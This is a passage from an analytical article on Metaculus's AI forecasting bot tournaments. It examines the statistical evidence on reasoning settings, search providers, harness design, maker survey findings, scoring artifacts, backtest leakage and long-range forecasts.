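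The sign test's p-value of 0.004 assumes that the eight pairs are independent, but they all answered the same questions. For example, if more reasoning makes every model lean towards No, all eight would gain together in a season when most questions resolve No. If the gaps between the two settings had a correlation of 0.2 from pair to pair, eight wins out of eight would happen by luck about 3% of the time, and at a correlation of 0.5, 11% of the time (both derived). More reasoning probably does help, but the evidence is weaker than it would be if the pairs were independent.

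The results for search tools were less clear. Eleven Metac Bots used the model DeepSeek-R1 with different search set-ups. Perplexity's Sonar Pro came first with 3.5 points per question (95% interval −2.0 to 9.0), ahead of AskNews with 3.2 (−0.3 to 6.8). Metaculus concluded that no provider was clearly better than another. But the test could reliably detect a difference between those two only if the true gap was about 7 points or more (derived, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between their errors).

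One of the eleven bots did no research, and even its interval overlapped AskNews's. Search almost certainly matters more than that overlap suggests. Metaculus cites a live test of another system, AIA Forecaster, whose Brier score was 3.6 times worse without search. However, AskNews's interval did not overlap those of three other bots, two using Exa and one using Google. That is some evidence that those three were worse, but with 55 possible pairs among the eleven bots, a gap of that size could also be luck.

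After Q1 2025, Wilson and Bash reported that the search provider AskNews did better than Exa and Perplexity. But when Metaculus later compared the providers over three seasons of 2025, the leader changed from season to season and no advantage was statistically significant.

A prompt that beats another in development can also do worse than it in a tournament. Metaculus tuned a prompt for GPT-4.1 to bring its forecasts close to the Community Prediction, and on that measure it beat the standard prompt. In Fall 2025, scored on the real outcomes of about 350 questions, the tuned bot averaged 2.8 points per question and the standard one 4.7. That gap may be luck, since it is one to two standard errors if the score differences have a standard deviation of 18 to 35 points (derived). In Spring 2026 the tuned bot came seventh of the 65 Metac Bots, ahead of GPT-5.2 at its standard setting.

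Even a careful comparison of bot designs needs a simple baseline forecast. Before running the experiment in *I Ran Five Diverse AI Agents Against Five Clones for 14 Nights*, Jozefiak (2026) wrote down a prediction that five agents with different roles and information would beat five identical copies. The diverse agents did better on 9 of 14 nights, with a Brier score of 0.0225 against 0.0275, but coin flips would give at least nine wins about 21% of the time (derived). More seriously, a forecaster who gave the same probability every time would have tied with both groups, so the experiment showed no forecasting skill to attribute to either design.

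### A better harness or a newer model?

The Metac Bots also serve as a baseline for judging other bots' harnesses, because their own is so simple. The table follows the highest-placed Metac Bot, and the last column is derived.

| Season | Model | Place | Share of the field at or above that place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | GPT-4o | 4th of 55 | 7% |
| Q4 2024 | o1-preview | 6th of 44 | 14% |
| Q1 2025 | o1 | 1st of 45 | 2% |
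| Q2 2025 | o3 | 2nd of 96 | 2% |
| Fall 2025 | Plain harness | 14th of 134 | 10% |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.1, high reasoning | 18th of 173 | 10% |

In Fall 2025 a modified Metac Bot, which could run a series of searches on its own, did slightly better and came 10th. Spring 2026 was the first season with no Metac Bot in the top ten.

Metaculus's best bot placed 1st in Q1 2025, 2nd in Q2 and 18th in Spring 2026. The drop from 1st to 18th looks steeper than it was because the field almost quadrupled. But Metaculus runs many of the added bots itself, and outside developers built all 17 bots that finished ahead of its best one in Spring 2026. Metaculus attributes the change to models getting better at using a harness.

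Newer models probably explain part of it. Nine of the ten highest-placed makers who answered Metaculus's survey used GPT-5.4 in their final forecast, while the best Metac Bot ran GPT-5.1 all season.

Comparisons between bots using the same model are better evidence that the harness matters. In Q1 2025 a hobbyist's bot called twsummerbot, which used only GPT-4o and its smaller version, finished eighth, while the Metac Bot running GPT-4o finished second to last. In Fall 2025 the five best bots built on GPT-5 beat the Metac Bot on the same model by 5 to 11 points per question. Those leads are somewhat inflated because Metaculus picked the five for their high scores. Shrinkage lowered most of the Spring 2026 leaders' scores by one to three points, and a similar reduction here would still leave these bots ahead. So good harnesses do help, but the comparison covers five whole programs and doesn't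 show which parts are worth copying.

After Q2 2025, Metaculus concluded that the model mattered more than the harness, but after Fall 2025 its headline was that harness choices matter much more when everyone uses a frontier model. Both conclusions can be true without any change in how bots work. If 34 of 39 surveyed makers use a frontier model, differences between models can explain little of the spread in their scores, so whatever still varies will look more important.

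### What the makers' surveys found

After each season, Metaculus asks makers how they built their bots and correlates the answers with the bots' scores, on a scale from −1 to +1. It received 39 replies for Fall 2025, 29 of them from prize winners. The Spring 2026 analysis tested 33 features across up to 42 bots, each with at least 100 scored questions. The table compares the main fall findings with the spring results.

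| Feature | Fall 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Caps forecasts at a maximum and minimum | +0.48 (p = 0.005) | −0.03 (p = 0.85) |
| Calculates base rates explicitly | +0.38 (p = 0.032) | +0.02 (p = 0.91) |
| Number of research sources | +0.42 | +0.19 (p = 0.23) |
| Looks up similar questions | 34% of winners, no non-winners (p = 0.04) | +0.34 (p = 0.031) |
| Language-model calls per question | About 28 for winners, 7 for others (p = 0.022) | +0.20 (p = 0.21) |
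| Hours spent on development | +0.08 | +0.32 (p = 0.039) |

The two findings about forecasting technique that had seemed strongest, on capping and base rates, did not hold across both seasons. The comparison differed somewhat between seasons, though, because the fall figures for these two features compare prize winners only with one another. That alone could change a correlation, since a bot that wins money without capping its forecasts probably has some other strength, which distorts any comparison among winners.

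The winner's curse applies to features as well as to bots. Metaculus singled out capping because it had the strongest correlation among the fall winners. If 33 features unrelated to accuracy were tested on about 30 bots, the largest correlation would typically be about 0.43, positive or negative (derived). Capping's correlation of 0.48 is not much higher.

In spring the strongest correlation was +0.42, for using GPT-5.4. With 33 irrelevant features, the strongest would typically be about 0.38 (derived). Four features had p-values below 0.05, when luck alone would produce one or two, and none survived the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The smallest p-value was 0.007, and to pass on its own it would have had to be below 0.0015.

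Looking up similar questions, including ones on prediction markets, has the strongest evidence of a repeated result. The association was positive in both seasons, with uncorrected p-values of 0.04 and 0.031. The associations for using more sources and more model calls also had the same sign in both seasons, but their spring results are consistent with no effect.

Even a correlation that lasts may not reflect a cause. Makers who spend more hours may also pay for better models and read their logs more closely. According to *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best*, the survey is compulsory for prize winners and optional for everyone else, and the makers of only 48 of the 180 scored bots answered it. Some habits are also too common to test. In fall, 86% of winners combined several forecasts, so any comparison rests on the few who didn't. In spring, combining forecasts had a correlation of −0.19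 with the score, but that isn't a reason to stop combining them.

Rescoring old forecasts is a fairer way to test a single step in a bot's process. Metaculus adjusted the bots' forecasts from the first half of 2025 using Platt scaling, which changes probabilities to match how often events happened. The Brier score on yes-or-no questions improved by 0.016 (p = 0.0005). The forecasts were otherwise identical, so the gain comes from the adjustment. However, a correction fitted to past forecasts may help less on new ones.

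Bot makers often give conflicting explanations for their results. In *Strategy Advice from AI Forecasting Bot Makers*, one maker says base rates were the biggest improvement, although the survey found no relationship between base rates and score. Another blames a poor season on switching to Claude Opus 4.6, but bots that used that model did slightly, though not significantly, better than the rest.

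A third maker placed 20th in fall with a simple bot, added several features at once, and dropped to about 63rd. The maker concluded that complexity without testing can hurt badly. That may well be true, but regression to the mean and stronger rivals would also push a 20th-placed bot down, and one of the new features made the bot refuse to forecast when its research was thin. We can't tell from the drop alone how much each of these contributed. Another maker reported changing the bot so quickly early on that it was hard to tell real improvement from noise, and would run several versions in parallel next time.

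### Points that don't come from better forecasts

Some differences in score have little to do with judging what will happen. For example, some bots put spikes of probability on whole numbers. Suppose the answer must be a whole number, and one bot draws a smooth curve while another squeezes the same probability into spikes that cover half the range. The spikes are twice as high as the curve, so the second bot's log score is better by ln 2, or about 0.69, even though both bots make the same prediction about the outcome. Doubling the probability given to the right answer on a yes-or-no question improves the log score by the same amount.

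Metaculus calls these spiky forecasts "porcupine" distributions. When it finds a question likely to produce them, such as how many aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month, it converts the question to a whole-number format. Human forecasters draw their curves on a screen and can't easily make such spikes, so any question left unconverted would make bots look better than they are in a comparison with the Pros. GreeneiBot2's maker also mentions spikes. They are the right way to answer a question in the whole-number format, but it is unknown how much they added to the bot's score on other questions.

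Missed questions matter more often. The maker of nostreambot, which finished 11th in Spring 2026 and was the best bot with public code, estimated that it lost about 150 points by missing ten questions and 80 through a single mistake with units. GreeneiBot2 beat Preseen-Atlas by 149 points (derived), so a server failure lasting less than a day could have changed the winner.

Makers reported other bugs in their replies. One bot lost 90 points because its maker had not told it to assume that the event had not happened yet. Another maker added an expensive model that used up the daily budget in about four questions, after which every forecast silently defaulted to 50%. A customer would care about reliability, but ranking higher because rival bots failed is not evidence of a better forecasting method.

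### Successes that reach the public

Outside tournaments, people mostly hear about forecasting systems that did well. At a prediction-market conference in 2026, one founder told Scott Alexander that an AI system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the betting site Kalshi. Another said their system was beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that he believes them, though he allowed that the second result could be luck.

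Luck is unlikely to explain turning $35 into $2 million. Someone who places only fair bets has at most a 1 in 57,000 chance of ever doing so (derived from Ville's inequality). Among tens of thousands of gamblers, one might manage it, and people would probably hear only about that one. But few gamblers run forecasting companies, so the lucky one is unlikely to be among them. The 25% is much easier to reach by chance. A fund with no real edge, whose annual returns have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, would do that well in about one year in six (derived).

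The profit doesn't show that the system forecasts better than people do on a given set of questions. A trader chooses which questions to bet on, and can make money by finding the few prices that are badly wrong. Alexander thinks speed and diligence explain much of the advantage, since an AI system can check hundreds of markets a week. The founder did not expect to repeat the profit, because the system had already made the easy trades and rivals with similar systems had entered the markets.

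Backtests, which score a system on past questions, can mislead because information about the outcomes can leak in. A search tool limited to pages from before a certain date may still return a page that someone has updated since. Asking a model to ignore what it knows about the outcomes does not work either. Metaculus cites a study that found a 52% gap in Brier score between models that pretended not to know the outcomes and models that did not know them.

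The developers of AIA Forecaster reported a Brier score of 0.108 on old ForecastBench questions, against 0.111 for the superforecasters. They found leaks in 1.65% of search results, so a system that reads 20 results per question would encounter a leak on about 28% of questions (derived, if leaks are independent). Not every leak gives away the answer, but knowing the answers to about 3% of questions would be enough to produce the whole lead of 0.003 (derived). The system's live test covered 64 markets, which its developers said was too few to distinguish its accuracy from the market price's.

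An earlier system, by Phan and colleagues, scored 0.0934 on 177 past questions, slightly better than the human crowd's 0.0952 (lower is better). The researchers had adjusted the system's forecasts with Platt scaling but had not adjusted the crowd's. Without Platt scaling, the system scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd. Another researcher could not reproduce the original result on different questions.

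Backtests with a strict cutoff are more useful than a tournament win for judging a bot's design. Mantic uses them to choose between designs and has also done well in live tournaments. But hobbyists who do no backtesting have kept pace with teams that do, and Metaculus lists how well backtests predict live results as an open question.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent* (2026), written with Mantic, describes a small model that the companies trained to research and forecast. On 200 numeric questions from after the model's knowledge cutoff, it was roughly as accurate as Claude Fable 5.2 at a medium setting, at a fifteenth of the cost. Luck affects the accuracy comparison much more than the cost comparison. If the two systems' score differences vary from question to question as much as those between the bot team and the Pros, by 18 to 42 points, 200 questions would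 reliably reveal a true gap only if it were at least about 4 to 8 points (derived). Some of the questions came from Mantic's own platform, and both companies sell the products they were testing.

The same article gives an extreme example of how counting wins favors overconfident forecasts. It simulates 250 outcomes and scores a well-calibrated forecast against an overconfident one. The overconfident forecast scores higher 60% of the time, but the calibrated one's average log score is 1.16 higher, or 116 points on Metaculus's scale. A developer who counted wins over 200 such questions would almost always choose the worse forecast (derived).

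### From months to decades

Good Judgment argues that short-term questions necessarily limit what the bot tournament can show, and arithmetic supports the point.

Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening each month, and a bot puts the chance at 0.5%. On a question that closes in three months, the right answer is 3.0% and the bot forecasts 1.5%. This mistake lowers its score by about 0.6 points per question on average, which is too little to detect in any season. On a question that closes in 15 years, the right answer is 84% and the bot forecasts 59%, and the same mistake lowers its score by about 14 points (all derived). A bot can therefore do very well in tournaments while misjudging how fast the world changes. The prompt that the Metac Bots share includes the advice that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo, which is sensible over three months but riskier over 15 years.

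Nobody can check a bot's long-range forecasts directly before the bot is obsolete. Alexander asked two AI forecasters for the probability that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. FutureSearch's system gave 7% and Preseen's gave 8.8%, while a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%, depending on how one read the question. The agreement is reassuring, but forecasters who read the same evidence can all make the same mistake.

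AI progress is the clearest case of that so far. Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year, and that AI specialists have sometimes done better than superforecasters. The two systems put the chance of a US–China treaty to slow AI development, backed by cryptographic checks on data centres, at 1% and 2.2%. Alexander decided the question was probably outside what they are good at, and admitted that this was the first time their forecasts had seriously challenged his views.

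Questions about the effects of a decision are harder still to score, since only one version of events happens. The Forecasting Research Institute is trying to get around this with *Freeciv*, a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization*. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and play it forward many times to measure the effects of the change and compare them with an AI system's predictions. Real events are harder to forecast than a game, but Alexander sees no obvious reason why the drop in accuracy from ordinary questions to causal ones should differ between the two.
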